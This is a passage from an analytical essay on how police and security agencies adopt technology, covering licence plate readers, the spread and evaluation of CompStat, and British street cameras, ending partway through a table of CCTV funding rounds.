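# How police and security agencies adopt technology, and what the record predicts for agentic AI

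## The agencies, the technologies and the idea of a hype cycle

Police forces, border agencies and airport security services are public bodies with the legal power to stop, search or detain people. Over the past three decades they have bought many new tools, including CompStat (the New York police's system of management by crime statistics), street cameras, body-worn cameras, software that forecasts crime, and passenger scanners. They often bought a tool before anyone had tested whether it worked. Unlike drug companies, companies that sell to the police usually don't have to run trials before selling a product, even though their customers can take away a person's liberty.

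*Research on the Impact of Technology on Policing Strategy* (Strom, 2016) cites the criminologists David Weisburd and Peter Neyroud, who argued in 2011 that police adopt technology before adequately evaluating its effects. Adoption here means an agency's decision to buy or introduce a technology. Whether officers then use it routinely and whether anyone benefits are separate questions, which agencies often do not distinguish clearly in their own records.

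### Who buys police technology

The United States has an unusually large number of buyers of police technology. The 2012 directory from which Strom's team drew its sample lists 15,847 state, county, municipal and tribal agencies. Seventy per cent have fewer than 25 sworn officers, a fifth have four or fewer, and 4 per cent have 250 or more. In a typical town, the police chief chooses a product and the council approves the spending.

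Federal grant-makers can change that decision. In the late 1990s the Department of Justice began to pay state police and highway patrols to put cameras in their cars. According to Strom, 11 per cent of these agencies had in-car cameras in 2000, before the money went out, and nearly three-quarters had them by 2004. It is hard to say how many would have bought cameras anyway, because 47 state agencies had taken a grant by 2002, leaving almost no agencies without one for comparison.

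Buying decisions are more centralized in other countries. In France, the interior ministry runs both the national police and the gendarmerie, so one contract can equip most of the country. England and Wales are in between, with 43 territorial forces that get much of their money from the Home Office. Airport screening and immigration enforcement in the United States are also centralized. In each case, one federal agency buys for the whole country with money from Congress. A count of adopters therefore builds up over years when there are thousands of small buyers, but looks more like a single step when there is one central buyer.

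Police sometimes start using a technology without anyone in charge deciding to adopt it. Hill and O'Connor (2024), in *Towards a Macro-Level Theoretical Understanding of Police Services' Acquisition of Risk Technologies*, describe how members of several Canadian police services accepted a free trial of facial recognition software from the company Clearview AI. The officers appear to have used it without oversight, and possibly without their leaders' knowledge. ICJIA, Illinois's criminal justice research agency, also mentions free trials of license plate readers on squad cars. It repeats a point made by the criminologists Peter Grabosky and Julie Ayling, that police, like ordinary shoppers, "may not always understand fully what they are getting".

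### Does strategy drive the purchase?

A rational police agency would decide how to police before choosing tools. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the US Department of Justice, funded a study of whether American agencies do this. RTI International, a research institute, conducted it with the Police Executive Research Forum, a membership body for police leaders.

In 2014, Strom's team sent a survey to more than 1,200 agencies. They included every agency with 250 or more officers, because a simple random sample would have caught very few of them, and then weighted the replies to match the national mix of size, region and type. Of the agencies surveyed, 776 (60.5 per cent) replied. The team dropped 27 that had answered almost nothing, leaving 749. A separate analysis covered 302 large agencies. Researchers also visited 22 agencies to interview leaders, users and IT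 directors.

Each agency rated the importance of eight policing strategies to its mission on a scale from 1 to 5. The strategies included community policing, which relies on partnership with residents, and hot-spot policing, which concentrates on the places that generate the most calls. Each agency also reported which of 38 technologies it had used in the past two years. For six of those technologies, the team ran regressions to test whether the strategy ratings predicted use after controlling for agency size, region and type.

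Nationally, the team found few links between the kind of policing an agency stressed and the technology it used. Agencies that stressed community policing were more likely to use social media, and those that stressed predictive policing were more likely to use licence plate readers. Agency size made a far more visible difference. The average agency had used about 10 of the 38 technologies, and the average large agency about 18. The gap varies widely by technology, as these figures from the survey show.

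| Technology used in the past two years | All agencies | Agencies with 250+ officers |
|---|---|---|
| Car cameras | 70% | 69% |
| Regional or national information sharing | 68% | 92% |
| Social media for public communication | 68% | 81% |
| Software to track mobile phones | 39% | 73% |
| Crime mapping | 31% | 81% |
| Licence plate readers | 20% | 70% |
| Data-mining tools | 10% | 47% |
| Acoustic gunshot detection | 1% | 15% |

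*Harmonizing Police Technology Acquisitions with Policing Strategy* (Haskins and Chapman, 2018), NIJ's own summary of the work, describes purchases as often ad hoc and based on executive staff decisions, perceived needs, community demands and available funding. Hendrix and colleagues analysed the same 749 agencies in *Strategic Policing Philosophy and the Acquisition of Technology* (2019) and also found few links between strategy and technology. ICJIA reads their result as possible evidence for an "entropic" account of organisations, in which purchases have no clear connection to a purpose. The best-known version of this account is the 1972 "garbage can" model by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, in which solutions sit inside an organisation until a problem arises that someone can attach them to.

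The national result deserves some caution. Agencies largely agreed about traditional "professional" policing, rating it 4.79 out of 5 on average, so those ratings could do little to predict which agencies would buy technology. Agreement does not explain the weak links for predictive policing, which averaged 3.54, or for zero-tolerance policing, which targets minor disorder and averaged 3.29, because agencies differed widely over both. But the national sample consists mostly of very small departments. Among large agencies the links were stronger, and those that stressed hot-spot or community policing made more use of mapping, plate readers and social media. Even for large agencies, a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether, for example, a department bought mapping software to police hot spots or took up hot-spot policing because it already had the maps.

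Strom also concluded that technology was improving efficiency, communication and information sharing, but had not had a "game-changing" effect on how police prevent crime. The survey evidence for this is the agencies' own ratings of how important each tool was to their work. The site visits suggested that agencies often install technology without a clear plan to measure its success. One department reported a plate reader system in the survey, but when the researchers telephoned, they learned that it had recently shut the system down.

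### The S-shaped adoption curve

The standard account of how new things spread comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). The cumulative share of agencies that have adopted a technology, plotted against time, usually forms a stretched S. It rises slowly at first because there are few adopters to copy. It steepens when there are many adopters to observe and many agencies still to persuade, then flattens as fewer agencies are left to persuade. Forecasters often fit a logistic curve to it. The ceiling can be well below 100 per cent, since some agencies will never want the product or be able to afford it.

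Rogers divided adopters, from earliest to latest, into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. In Hill and O'Connor's summary, innovators are venturesome and can withstand failures, while laggards are sceptics who wait for empirical evidence and for pressure from other adopters. These labels fit policing awkwardly, because a chief who declines to buy a technology until someone has run a trial counts as a laggard.

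Strom doubts that police agencies fit these groups, since one department may be far behind on plate readers but an innovator with body cameras. A cumulative adoption curve can also keep rising while actual use declines, because it still counts agencies that have stopped using the technology. Strom cites an analysis of federal survey data in which 48 per cent of smaller agencies had stopped using crime-mapping software within two years, compared with 2.7 per cent of larger ones.

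Estimates of how many police agencies use a technology can vary widely. Strom collected estimates of plate reader use from the early 2010s that range from 16 per cent of local departments in a federal survey, to 23 per cent in a survey of 305 agencies, to about 70 per cent in a RAND Corporation study. They probably differ because the researchers sampled different kinds of agency. With so many tiny departments, the share of agencies using a technology is also a poor guide to how many officers have it or how many residents encounter it.

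### Gartner's hype cycle

The other familiar curve comes from Gartner, a research and advisory firm that introduced its "hype cycle" in the 1990s and now issues versions for dozens of fields. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025* (2025) describes five phases. An Innovation Trigger, such as a breakthrough or a product launch, gets people talking. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, usage grows, but there is more hype than proof. In the Trough of Disillusionment, the excitement fades and early adopters report poor performance and low returns. On the Slope of Enlightenment, some users see benefits and others learn how to adapt the product to their own organisations. On the Plateau of Productivity, the technology becomes mainstream. Gartner says that innovations usually take three to five years to move through the cycle and that some drop out along the way.

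The hype cycle has done badly when researchers have examined it as a forecasting model, although many technologies have had a period of excitement and then one of disappointment. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner´s hype cycle approach*, separated two theories that the chart combines, a surge of expectation and an S-curve of technological performance, and compared the model with a series of Gartner's charts. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for technologies that passed through the peak, the disappointment and the recovery. They found inconsistencies between the model and the firm's reports, and suggested that researchers might do better to look for peaks and recoveries within existing models of technology life cycles.

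The more serious problem with the hype cycle is that neither axis has an agreed unit. The vertical axis stands for expectations, and Gartner says the horizontal axis relates them to "the proven value of that innovation over time". Two analysts could place the same product in different phases, and no observation would settle which was right. A product that never recovers from its trough does not refute the model either, because Gartner allows for products that drop out. In its small print, Gartner describes its publications as opinions that readers should not take as statements of fact.

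Gartner publishes an edition of its hype cycle for this field. The 2025 *Hype Cycle for Public Safety and Law Enforcement* came out on 20 August, according to Hexagon (2025), a software supplier, which announced that Gartner had named it there as a "Sample Vendor". Cognyte, an Israeli software firm, issued a press release about its listing under predictive analytics. T-Mobile's *Hype Cycle for public safety* offered police and emergency services the 2024 edition, along with a prediction that AI will dispatch 15 per cent of emergency calls by 2028. Suppliers thus use the chart as sales material, which probably adds to the excitement it is supposed to track.

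Gartner (2025) has a separate edition of its hype cycle for government services. According to Digital Terminal's *Gartner Highlights Next-Gen AI Trends Transforming Public Sector Innovation*, the firm placed AI agents at the Peak of Inflated Expectations in 2025. Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and databases, with little instruction between steps. A coercive setting is one in which the organisation can stop, search, detain, deport or use force against people.

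### Attention, adoption and evidence

Gartner's phases mix attention (people "talking"), adoption (rising "usage") and evidence ("proof"). A single line cannot show all three, because they don't always move together. A technology can fall out of the news while agencies keep buying it, or spread to most of the country before anyone has learned whether it works.

Drawing three separate curves is clearer. The attention curve tracks how much people discuss a technology and what they expect of it, and it can rise or fall. The adoption curve is Rogers's S-curve. The evidence curve tracks how many controlled evaluations have accumulated. These evaluations compare places or officers with the technology to similar ones without it, ideally assigned at random. The comparison matters because police often buy a tool when a problem is at its worst, and such problems tend to ease whatever police buy. A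 department that only counts crimes before and after a purchase may credit the tool with a fall that would have happened anyway.

The evidence lag is the distance between the second and third curves. It is the number of years between the date when half of the eventual adopters had committed and the first sound controlled evaluation, and it is negative if the evaluation came first. A lag of plus five years means that half of the eventual adopters had committed five years before the first such evaluation.

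Licence plate readers are cameras that check passing cars against lists of wanted vehicles. The New York and Sacramento police, among others, reported more arrests for car theft or fewer thefts after they introduced them. In a survey that Strom cites, 68 per cent of the agencies with readers said they recovered more stolen vehicles. But in a controlled study in 2010, researchers at George Mason University found no appreciable reduction in car theft when police used the readers in hot spots, and in 2011 a randomised experiment in Mesa, Arizona, found no relationship between the number of plates scanned and the rate of vehicle theft. ICJIA notes that one of the two trials did find more hits leading to arrests and recoveries. The readers seem to have helped officers find stolen cars but not to have reduced theft.

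At about the time of those trials, roughly a third of large agencies had plate readers. By 2014, 59 per cent of agencies with at least 100 officers had them, as did 70 per cent of those with at least 250. If nearly all large agencies eventually buy, the halfway point fell somewhere between 2010 and 2014, and the evidence lag is negative by up to four years. If adoption levels off nearer 70 per cent, half the eventual buyers had already committed by about 2010, and the lag is close to zero. Nobody knows the final share until adoption has levelled off, so the lag is much easier to calculate for an old technology than for a new one.

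On either interpretation, many large agencies bought plate readers after researchers had published discouraging results. Those purchases may have been reasonable, since the discouraging results were mainly about theft rates and a department may want the readers for investigations or for recovering cars. Still, discouraging early evidence does not guarantee that agencies will hold off on buying a technology.

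## Imitation and legitimacy in the spread of CompStat

The New York City Police Department introduced CompStat, its system for managing by crime statistics, in 1994, and by 2006 most large American departments had some version of it. CompStat needs little equipment beyond a database, mapping software and a large meeting room, and no large federal grant programme paid for it. Its spread is therefore a good test of how far police departments will copy one another without being paid to.

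### What New York introduced in 1994

In 2011 the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) brought about 70 police executives together near Baltimore to discuss CompStat. John Timoney, who had been New York's four-star chief in 1994, recalled that each of the department's 76 precinct captains had chosen his own priorities. Timoney had worked in an anti-crime unit, so he concentrated on crime. The captain of the neighboring precinct had come from Internal Affairs and cared most about internal affairs. The only department-wide strategy Timoney could recall was for preventing corruption.

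The new commissioner, William Bratton, assigned Jack Maple, a transit police lieutenant, to think only about crime. The first meetings took place monthly in Timoney's conference room, where a borough commander gave a presentation and took questions. The answers raised questions for people who weren't in the room. If a commander blamed shootings on drug dealers, the chiefs wanted the narcotics unit there, and if detectives complained that a prosecutor had released a suspect, the chiefs wanted the prosecutor there too. Within a year, about 150 people were meeting every week.

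*The Growth of Compstat in American Policing* (Weisburd, Mastrofski and colleagues, 2004) describes how the meetings then worked. Twice a week, precinct commanders reported to the department's top officers on crime in their areas and what they were doing about it. Screens showed each precinct's complaints, arrests, summonses and shootings, with maps of where crimes clustered and charts of the hours when they happened. Figures that had once reached commanders three to six months late now covered the previous week. When a precinct's turn came again, its commander had to show that he or she had carried out the plans from the last meeting.

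The department summed up the method in four principles: accurate and timely information, effective tactics, rapid deployment, and relentless follow-up (Willis, Mastrofski and Weisburd, 2007, *Making Sense of COMPSTAT*). The early meetings were harsh. Edmund Hartnett, a New York captain at the time, told the 2011 gathering that some careers ended in them. He added that Maple would forgive a commander for a rise in burglaries, but not for being unaware of them or having no plan.

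### The 1999 survey and its forecast

In August 1999, five years after New York began CompStat, the Police Foundation, a research body in Washington, surveyed the country's police departments. Weisburd and colleagues sent a questionnaire to all 515 departments that a federal directory listed with at least 100 sworn officers, and to a random sample of 100 departments with 50 to 99. They left out smaller departments, which they assumed lacked the resources and complexity for CompStat. After reminders by post and telephone, 86 per cent replied, a high rate for a postal survey.

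Among the large departments, 32.6 per cent had "implemented a Compstat-like program" and another 25.6 per cent were planning one. Among the smaller departments, 11 per cent had one and 29 per cent were planning one. Within the large group, almost 60 per cent of departments with 500 or more officers had a programme, against 31 per cent of those with 200 to 299. Departments in the South were more likely to have one than departments in the Northeast, New York's region.

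The team then tried to compare how fast CompStat was spreading with the spread of other inventions. They used delta t, a measure from Arnulf Grübler, who studied how technologies spread in fields such as energy, transport and farming. Delta t is the time an innovation takes to go from 10 per cent to 90 per cent of its final level of adoption. CompStat was far from its final level in 1999, so they had to extrapolate. They assumed that the number of new adopters each year would follow a bell curve, which makes the cumulative total an S-curve, and fitted the curve to the counts for 1995 to 1998. They also assumed that every large department would eventually adopt CompStat.

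On those assumptions, adoption passed 10 per cent in 1996.4 (about May 1996) and would pass 90 per cent in 2006.6, so

delta t = 2006.6 − 1996.4 = 10.2 years.

In Grübler's two samples, only 13 to 25 per cent of technologies had spread that widely within fifteen years. Weisburd's team concluded that CompStat would rank among the fastest-spreading innovations if the early pattern held.

The pattern did not hold. For *The Co-Implementation of Compstat and Community Policing*, Willis, Kochel and Mastrofski (2010) surveyed large municipal and county departments in spring and summer 2006, almost exactly when the curve should have reached 90 per cent, and found that 60 per cent had CompStat. A later survey by Mastrofski and Fridell, in *Police Departments' Adoption of Innovative Practices*, covered a research panel of mostly medium and large agencies.

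| Date of survey | Replies | Had CompStat | Planned it | Level on the 1999 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1999 | 445 of 515 | 33% | 26% | about a third |
| Mid-2006 | 355 of 566 | 60% | 11% | about 90% |
| Late 2013 | 76 of 101 | 72% | not asked | nearly 100% |

The samples differ, as the 2006 survey left out sheriffs' departments and the 2013 panel was small, but the 2006 gap of about 30 percentage points is too large for sampling to explain. Mastrofski and Fridell also wrote that the rapid early diffusion had not been sustained. By their count, which includes only departments with a formal written policy, CompStat took nine years to go from 10 to 50 per cent. The same rise takes about five years on the 1999 curve.

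The forecast's main weakness was that Weisburd's team let the curve rise to 100 per cent, although 42 per cent of large departments had just told them that they neither had a programme nor planned one. If every department with a plan had gone ahead and no other had joined, the total would have been 58 per cent, very close to the 60 per cent that the 2006 survey found. Nobody has shown that the same departments make up the two figures, so the match may be partly luck. Even so, the departments' stated plans would have given a far better forecast than a curve fitted to four years of data. Fewer departments reported starting in 1999 than in 1998, which may have been an early sign of slowing. The team reasonably left 1999 out of the fit because some departments had answered before the year was over.

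*CompStat does reduce crime* (Route Fifty, 2015) reported a widely repeated PERF finding that 79 per cent of medium to large departments used some form of CompStat, which is higher than the figures in the table. But PERF had surveyed its own members, who are not typical. In the 2006 survey, 58 per cent of the departments that combined CompStat with community policing belonged to PERF, compared with 37 per cent of those with community policing alone.

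### Counting adoption by label

Eighteen large departments in the 1999 survey, about one in eight of those that reported having a CompStat-like programme, dated it to before 1994, when New York had not yet invented the name. Weisburd and colleagues think that these departments believed they had already been doing the essential things. The questionnaire gave them some reason to believe this, because it listed eleven features associated with CompStat before asking about a programme. Many departments had some of those features early. Thirty per cent said that for at least six years they had used data to assess progress towards objectives, and 26 per cent said that they had held regular meetings with district commanders to review it for as long.

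A survey that counts departments using the CompStat label can therefore miss those that hold similar meetings under another name or none, such as Minneapolis, which called its version CODEFOR. A broader question can catch them, but it also brings in departments whose chief only recognises a familiar idea. San Jose's chief in the early 2000s rejected the New York model but still had his captains report in turn on crime in their divisions, so whether San Jose counts as an adopter depends on how the question is worded.

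The label also covers very different amounts of activity. In the 2006 survey, 60 per cent of large departments had CompStat, but only 55 per cent of those, or about a third of all large departments, called it a major part of their organisation and operations. The survey also asked which practices departments had mostly or completely put in place. Hot-spot policing was the most common, at 83 per cent, and 65 per cent used crime statistics widely in operational decisions. But only 36 per cent had set specific targets for reducing crime, and 21 per cent had replaced middle managers who missed their goals. Targets and the removal of commanders were central to New York's version, so many departments seem to have adopted the name without the practices that could damage careers.

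Some departments also drop CompStat, and some later resume it, which a cumulative count of adopters does not show. A Justice Department official told the 2011 gathering that reports of cities modifying or abandoning CompStat had prompted the discussion. Baltimore, which had copied New York closely, suspended its meetings for a month because commanders kept going over the same problems. It then resumed them in a new format, giving each district notice of its turn.

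### Two explanations for adoption

Researchers have offered two main explanations for why departments adopted CompStat. In the first, which Willis and colleagues call technical, a police department adopts a new way of working because it produces better results, as a firm in a competitive market would. Bratton described his own reform in these terms, with crime reduction as the profit and criminals as the competition. If this explanation is right, departments should turn to CompStat when crime is rising, carefully examine the evidence that it works, and adapt it to local conditions.

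The other explanation is institutional and goes back to a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. Some organisations have no real competitors and produce something that is hard to measure, so outsiders judge them by whether they look the way a good organisation should. For a police chief, these outsiders include the mayor, the council and the local newspaper. An organisation that adopts a respected practice gains legitimacy with the people who fund it, whether or not the practice improves its work. It also has a reason to keep the practice separate from its daily routines, since changing those routines is disruptive and may expose failures. Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling.

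Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, also sociologists, distinguished three ways such pressure makes organisations alike. In mimetic imitation, an organisation that is unsure what works copies one that others regard as successful. In normative imitation, it follows the standards of its profession and of recognised experts. In coercive imitation, it adopts what another organisation, such as a funder or a legislature, has the power to require.

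There is strong evidence that departments imitated New York. Most departments that watched a CompStat meeting before starting their own watched one in New York. Even among the largest departments without a programme, 90 per cent told the Police Foundation they were familiar with New York's. Mike Farrell, a deputy commissioner in New York, said in 2011 that so many outsiders used to attend that the meetings seemed like a stop for the city's tour buses. Some visitors copied what was easiest to see. According to Timoney, many departments went home believing the method was to "just bring somebody up and start yelling at them".

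Professional networks probably helped CompStat spread too. PERF members were more likely to have it, but so were large departments. Large departments may also be more likely to join PERF, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In 1996, Harvard's Kennedy School and the Ford Foundation gave CompStat an award for innovation in government, which would have reassured chiefs who wanted expert approval.

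Coercion played a much smaller part in the spread of CompStat. By contrast, from 1994 the federal government gave out billions of dollars in grants that often required departments to adopt community policing, and in the 2006 survey about half of departments gave a federal grant requirement as a reason for adopting it. In Mastrofski and Fridell's panel, formal policies on community policing took five years to spread from 10 to 50 per cent of agencies, while CompStat took nine. By 2013 more than 97 per cent of the panel had community policing. The comparison suggests that imitation works faster when there is funding for it, although the two reforms differ in other ways and community policing is vague enough for almost any department to claim it.

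Departments also had technical motives. Weisburd and colleagues asked chiefs to rank their goals. Chiefs who had recently adopted CompStat gave more weight to reducing serious crime and to managers' control over operations than chiefs who had no plans for it, and less weight to officers' skills and morale. In 2006, 91 per cent of departments with CompStat said they had adopted it to reduce crime. But a chief who mainly wanted to look modern would give the same answer, so we can't tell from the surveys which explanation is better. Answering that requires a closer look at what departments did before and after they adopted CompStat.

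### Lowell, Minneapolis and Newark

Willis and colleagues studied three police departments closely in 2000 and 2001. They chose departments that had reported a high level of implementation in the 1999 survey, to avoid studying half-finished programmes. Lowell, Massachusetts, had 260 officers, Minneapolis had 919 and Newark had 1,445. The researchers watched 36 department-level CompStat meetings, carried out 70 formal interviews and collected questionnaires from 450 patrol officers.

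Rising crime does not explain why any of the three cities adopted CompStat. Overall crime had been falling for at least a year in Minneapolis and Newark when they started, and for at least four years in Lowell. Minneapolis and Newark had more specific worries. The murder rate in Minneapolis had risen from 16 per 100,000 people in 1992–94 to 22 in 1995–97, and Newark's residents had passed a vote of no confidence in their police. Lowell's chief said that CompStat fitted his vision for the department.

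None of the people interviewed expressed doubt that CompStat reduced crime, although no rigorous test existed when their departments adopted it. Their evidence was testimonials and before-and-after comparisons from New York. The departments put far more effort into learning how New York ran CompStat than into checking whether it worked. Lowell's chief heard about it from Bratton himself. Minneapolis officers attended a conference at the New York department, toured its precincts and then persuaded their chief, a close friend of Bratton's. Newark hired two of CompStat's designers, Maple and John Linder, as consultants. All three departments tried to reproduce the New York model with only minor changes, such as gentler meetings.

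A chief in the late 1990s could have defended adopting CompStat. Crime in New York had fallen substantially, experiments on whole police departments are hard to run, and copying an apparent success is often reasonable. But the three departments showed no interest in checking whether CompStat worked for them, which is a difficulty for the technical explanation. The researchers compared each department's practices against six elements that CompStat's designers and observers regard as central.

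| Element | What happened in the three departments |
|---|---|
| A clear mission to cut crime | Chiefs promoted it, but only Minneapolis set a numerical target |
| Accountability | District commanders felt it strongly; patrol officers mostly did not |
| Use of crime data | Figures arrived much faster, but commanders did little analysis |
| Command by district | Commanders had more say, but most specialist units stayed at headquarters |
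| Flexible use of officers | Little movement of officers between districts |
| New tactics | Rare; most responses were traditional |

The first three elements changed the most. District commanders now spent hours before each meeting reading reports and studying maps, and one in Lowell said that the meetings kept them honest. But the chiefs checked that commanders had answers and seldom tested whether the answers were good. The effect weakened quickly below the commanders. In each city, between 38 and 47 per cent of patrol officers said that holding officers accountable for crime on their beats was not at all important to their department's CompStat. In Lowell, 43 per cent said that their supervisor never discussed what had happened at the meetings.

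Crime data had a similarly limited effect. Minneapolis produced new crime maps every day, yet the researchers saw only one district commander there use them often. Commanders in the other two cities, which had no daily maps, said they could map crimes in their heads. They had little training in crime analysis and no expert staff. If a cluster of crimes disappeared, the department considered the problem solved and did not ask whether its response had caused this.

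The remaining three elements barely changed. Lowell and Newark divided officers between districts roughly by population or area, and when a Lowell commander suggested using CompStat data to allocate them, he got little response. Lowell's detectives blocked a plan to move their unit to the districts. Three or four went to each district, while about eleven stayed at headquarters to handle the most serious cases. The tactics discussed at meetings were familiar. When vandals smashed the windows of several parked cars in Lowell, the chief asked what the department had done in the past, and his deputy suggested cracking down on traffic violations in the hope of catching someone who would talk.

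Minneapolis went furthest in changing daily work, and it had the most trouble. It told officers to spend their free time on shift patrolling problem areas and enforcing the law on minor offences. Only 52 per cent of its patrol officers rated reducing violent crime as very important to the department's CompStat, compared with 77 per cent in Lowell and 82 per cent in Newark. Some complained that 911 calls went unanswered while they dealt with loiterers. Lowell and Newark avoided that conflict largely by leaving patrol work unchanged, as the idea of decoupling predicts.

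Willis's team concluded that the institutional explanation fitted better, both for the decision to adopt CompStat and for the pattern of change. The researchers had seen much the same in short visits to 16 other departments, which was their reply to the objection that the departments they studied had implemented CompStat badly and would have gained the technical benefits with better training. If nearly every department carries out a reform in the same partial way, poor management in individual departments is not a convincing explanation. An earlier report from the same project, *Compstat and Organizational Change* (2001), found that some elements of the design itself worked against each other in practice, and that the programme strengthened the traditional hierarchy. A commander who has to produce an answer within days has little time to study the causes of a problem, or to risk an experiment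 that may fail in front of the chief.

The three cases are weaker evidence about motives across the country. The researchers interviewed few people outside the departments, so they saw only part of the pressure that mayors, newspapers and residents put on chiefs.

### Whether CompStat reduced crime

New York's fall in crime persuaded other cities to adopt CompStat. Timoney recalled that crime had been falling by 2 or 3 per cent a year before 1994 and then dropped by double digits. Press accounts sometimes credited CompStat with the whole decline. Route Fifty wrote that people credited it with "reducing 63 percent of the crime in the city" between 1994 and 2012. But crime fell across the country in those years, including in places without CompStat. The FBI figures that PERF cited in 2011 imply that the national violent crime rate fell by about 40 per cent between 1994 and 2009.

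New York also changed several things at once. Jeffrey Fagan and colleagues found in 1998 that gun killings fell soon after CompStat began, but they could not separate its effect from those of extra officers, operations against illegal guns, and "broken windows" policing, which targets minor disorder. David Greenberg, a sociologist at New York University, later analysed crime trends in the city's precincts and found no sign that CompStat had reduced crime. However, every precinct got CompStat at the same time, so a study within New York has no precincts without it for comparison.

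Comparing cities avoids that problem. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, studied crime in the 50 largest American cities, 41 of which use some form of CompStat. Inimai Chettiar, who directed its justice programme, reported in Route Fifty's *More Police, Managed More Effectively, Really Can Reduce Crime* that crime was about 10 per cent lower in a city with CompStat than in an otherwise identical city without it, with a range of 5 to 15 per cent. The estimate held for violent crime, property crime and homicide. This is a far smaller claim than 63 per cent, and Chettiar said that policing explained only a fraction of the national fall in crime.

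Comparing otherwise identical cities is difficult because a city that adopts CompStat has often just appointed an energetic chief or introduced new patrol tactics. Statistical controls can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured. The College of Policing's *CompStat*, a review by the professional body for police in England and Wales, calls the evidence on crime limited for this reason. It notes that Eli Silverman, an academic advocate of CompStat, also thought the evidence insufficient to show that CompStat cuts crime.

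A study of smaller cities points to a related weakness. Pasha, a public management researcher at the University of North Carolina, followed a national sample of police departments in small and medium-sized cities over 14 years. CompStat was associated with some reduction in crime, which varied by type of offence. However, crime in the adopting cities seems to have followed a different trend even before they adopted CompStat. If it was already falling faster there, a comparison with other cities would credit CompStat with a decline that had already begun. Pasha also found that CompStat significantly raised the risk of arrest for Black people, especially juveniles.

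In the most rigorous experiment in this literature, a randomised field trial published in 2015, Brenda Bond and Anthony Braga compared CompStat meetings based on statistics with meetings focused on solving problems. The problem-solving meetings produced more innovation and stronger reductions in crime, according to the College of Policing's summary. This fits what Willis's team had seen in Lowell and Newark, where the pressure to have figures ready left little room for working out what to do about them. The experiment does not show whether an ordinary CompStat meeting is better than none.

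Together, these studies are consistent with a small benefit and rule out very little. They also came late. If adoption levels off at roughly the 72 per cent found in 2013, half of the eventual adopters had adopted CompStat by about 2000. Richard Rosenfeld and colleagues published their comparison of New York's homicide trend with those of other large cities in 2005, and the Brennan Center published its comparison of many adopting cities in 2015. The evidence lag is therefore about five years under a generous standard for sound evaluation and about fifteen under a strict one.

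### Pressure on the crime figures

All the results except those for homicide depend heavily on how well police record crime, and CompStat may itself change how they record it. Precinct commanders have to answer for crime counts that their own officers produce. They can lower the counts by preventing burglaries, but also by having officers record a burglary as something less serious or discourage the victim from reporting it. *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* (Sparrow, 2015) explains why departments rely so much on these counts. Few departments survey residents regularly, and clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve, are hard to measure consistently. Response times and arrest counts show how busy officers are without showing whether their work does any good.

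There is good evidence of some data manipulation. In 2012 the press reported that an internal New York police inquiry had confirmed it. The College of Policing cites work by John Eterno, Silverman and a colleague based on insiders' accounts, and warns that overemphasising accountability pushes leaders to deliver the numbers by any means. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) examined the question across American policing. According to a short summary recorded by Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, systems such as CompStat led to more arrests for minor offences, no fall in serious crime and substantial data manipulation.

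One reply from CompStat's defenders is that the pressure was milder than its reputation. Farrell pointed out that nobody in New York lost a job over a bad meeting, although repeated poor performances could harm a career. In Lowell, Minneapolis and Newark, nobody the researchers interviewed could remember a commander losing a post for poor results. Milder pressure weakens the motive to cheat but doesn't remove it, because poor results could still hurt a commander's chances of promotion.

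Chettiar replies that critics blame CompStat for tactics it does not require. In her view, it concerns what happens inside a department, and aggressive street stops are a separate choice. That is true of the method on paper, but departments that copied New York sometimes adopted its tactics as well as its meetings. Minneapolis adopted the same aggressive enforcement of minor offences that had led to complaints in New York, and Black residents and representatives of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, soon raised concerns that it unfairly targeted minorities.

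The best evidence against manipulation comes from crimes that are hard to hide. Franklin Zimring, a criminologist at Berkeley, checked New York's police figures against health department records of homicides and insurance claims for stolen cars, and found that the large fall in crime was real. The Brennan Center's estimate also held for homicide, which officers can't easily record as something else. Manipulation therefore can't explain New York's decline as a whole, but it could explain part of the 10 per cent difference in overall crime between cities with and without CompStat, because thefts and burglaries make up most of the total and officers have more discretion over how to record them.

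## Crisis and grant money in the spread of British street cameras

CompStat spread across the United States without a large grant programme, but street cameras in Britain spread slowly on local money until the government began to pay for them. These closed-circuit television (CCTV) cameras send pictures to a control room, where staff can watch or record them. Local councils run most street systems, and the police are the main users.

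Norris, McCahill and Wood (2004), in *The Growth of CCTV*, trace police use of cameras back to 1956, when the Durham force began using them to help a single officer work traffic lights. Fourteen forces had 67 cameras between them in 1969. Shops took up the technology more readily, to catch thieves. The first large system in public streets came in 1985 in Bournemouth, which was hosting the Conservative Party conference. The IRA had bombed the hotel used for the previous year's conference, killing five people. In 1991, still no more than ten British cities had open-street systems. These were small and locally funded, and often existed because of one enthusiastic police officer.

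### The Bulger murder and the first competition

In 1993 two ten-year-old boys led the toddler James Bulger out of a Merseyside shopping centre and killed him. The centre's cameras had recorded them leaving, and television news replayed the blurred pictures night after night. The cameras had not prevented the murder, but the pictures offered some hope that the police would catch the killers. Gill and Spriggs (2005) write in *Assessing the impact of CCTV*, an evaluation for the Home Office, that the arrests in this case and in the Brixton nail bombing of 1999 led to a universal assumption that CCTV was "a good thing". Few of the people who later applied for cameras distinguished between identifying a murderer and preventing thefts and fights in a town centre.

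Recorded crime was also rising steeply. Michael Howard, the Home Secretary, announced a competition for £2 million of central government money to pay for street cameras. Local partnerships that applied had to find matching money elsewhere, particularly from businesses. The Home Office received bids for 480 schemes and funded 106 of them, after raising its contribution to £5 million.

The government then ran three more competitions. Statewatch's *UK*, a civil liberties group's report on the second competition, says ministers made the final decisions with advice from a panel of technical experts, business people and academics. In 1999 the new Labour government replaced the competitions with a much larger programme, worth £153 million in England and Wales and £17 million in Scotland. The figures for awards before 1999 come from a ministerial answer in Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament.

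| Funding round | Bids | Schemes funded | Central government money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | 480 | 106 | £5m |
| 1996–97 | not published | 259 | £17m |
| 1997–98 | not published | 190 | £15m |
| 1998–99 | not published | 32 | £1.5m |
| 1999 programme, round one | 750 | about 340 | about £60m |
| 1999 programme, round two | over 800 | 352 | £79m |

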